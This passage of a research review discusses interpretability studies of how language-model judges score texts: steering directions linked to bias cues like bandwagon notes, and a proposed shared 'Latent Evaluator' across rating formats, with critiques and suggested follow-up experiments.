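One reason for caution is that they found the directions using only pairs whose score had moved at least two points the expected way. For unfavourable cues, the difference in activations must then include whatever makes the model write a lower number, especially in the last layer, where three of the four effects in the table were largest. Adding this difference to the activations for another answer would lower that answer's score even if the difference contained nothing about reviewers or extremists.

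Substituting another cue's direction tests this possibility, which a random direction can't do. Other cues' directions had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction, far more than random ones. This suggests that part of each direction is common to several cues and may simply represent "lower score". The rest seems to be specific to the cue, although the comparison favours each cue's own direction because Xu and colleagues tuned the strength for it.

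Steering also moved the scores about twice as far as the cue itself did. A strength chosen for its large effect can push the activations further than any ordinary text would. One could test the direction's role in normal use by taking an answer with the note about reviewers and resetting its activation along this direction to its value without the note. The share of the score drop that disappears would indicate how much of the bias passes through the direction. One could also subtract the direction from answers that had not lost points. If their scores rose as well, the intervention would be raising scores in general rather than removing a bias specifically.

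Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict which altered answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, the AUC was .82, compared with .62 for GPT-4o mini predicting from the text. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random answer that loses points above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives .50.

This comparison favours the activations, because GPT-4o mini had no training examples. The type of cue alone should predict a good deal, because bandwagon notes lowered Llama's scores by 1.56 points on average and emotional wording lowered them by only 0.07. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much the activations add.

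The experiments don't directly test for a halo effect, because the judges gave each answer only one overall score. A direction that lowers this score could represent a general impression, a specific reaction to the note, or just the choice of a lower number.

### A shared evaluator?

Work by Feldhus and colleagues bears more directly on the idea of a general evaluation inside the model. They had five open models judge grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, the quality of answers, and the sentiment of reviews. Each task had one version with ratings from 1 to 5 and another with labels such as yes and no. A model's answers to the two versions could disagree. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

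To trace a judgment, the researchers ran matched pairs of prompts that should get different ratings and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference. They then started from the activations of one prompt and restored only the most important connections from the other. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all the difference in ratings.

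Many of the important components were the same across tasks and in both output formats. Feldhus and colleagues call the part common to both formats the Latent Evaluator. On their account, it computes a judgment that other components, mostly in the last layers, convert into a number or label. Switching off the Latent Evaluator made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, doing so usually reduced performance on tests of factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of components. But the random sets were not matched for depth, and may have included components in early layers that every task needs.

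In the most direct test, the researchers transferred activations between formats. They recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations during a prompt that led to a rating of 5, then inserted them during a prompt that would normally lead to "No". If these activations encode the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes" or its equivalent. In Qwen2.5 7B, it changed in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on the fifth. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed in at most 25% of cases on any task. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate was 97% for sentence similarity and at most 5% for the other tasks.

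Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the components that produce the label, which may not work with a pattern from a different format. They acknowledge that the pattern itself could depend on the format in those cases. The account is therefore well supported for Qwen2.5 7B but much less certain for the other models.

Even in Qwen2.5 7B, a shared evaluator doesn't necessarily mean that the model forms a general impression of a text. The same components could carry a high value when the prompt asks about fluency and a low one when it asks about accuracy. The study couldn't show whether a text's fluency affects the model's judgment of its accuracy, because the tasks used different texts and asked for one judgment at a time.

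Transferring activations between rating dimensions could test this. An experimenter could record the shared components' activations while the model scores the fluency of a fluent summary with many factual errors, then insert them while the model scores the same summary's accuracy. If the model uses one general impression for both scores, the components already hold the same value and the accuracy score should hardly change, whereas it should rise if they hold separate judgments. Because the score could also stay the same if the transfer doesn't work, the experiment needs a second transfer into the same accuracy rating, using activations recorded while the model scores the accuracy of an accurate summary. A general impression would be the better explanation only if the second transfer raised the score and the first did not.
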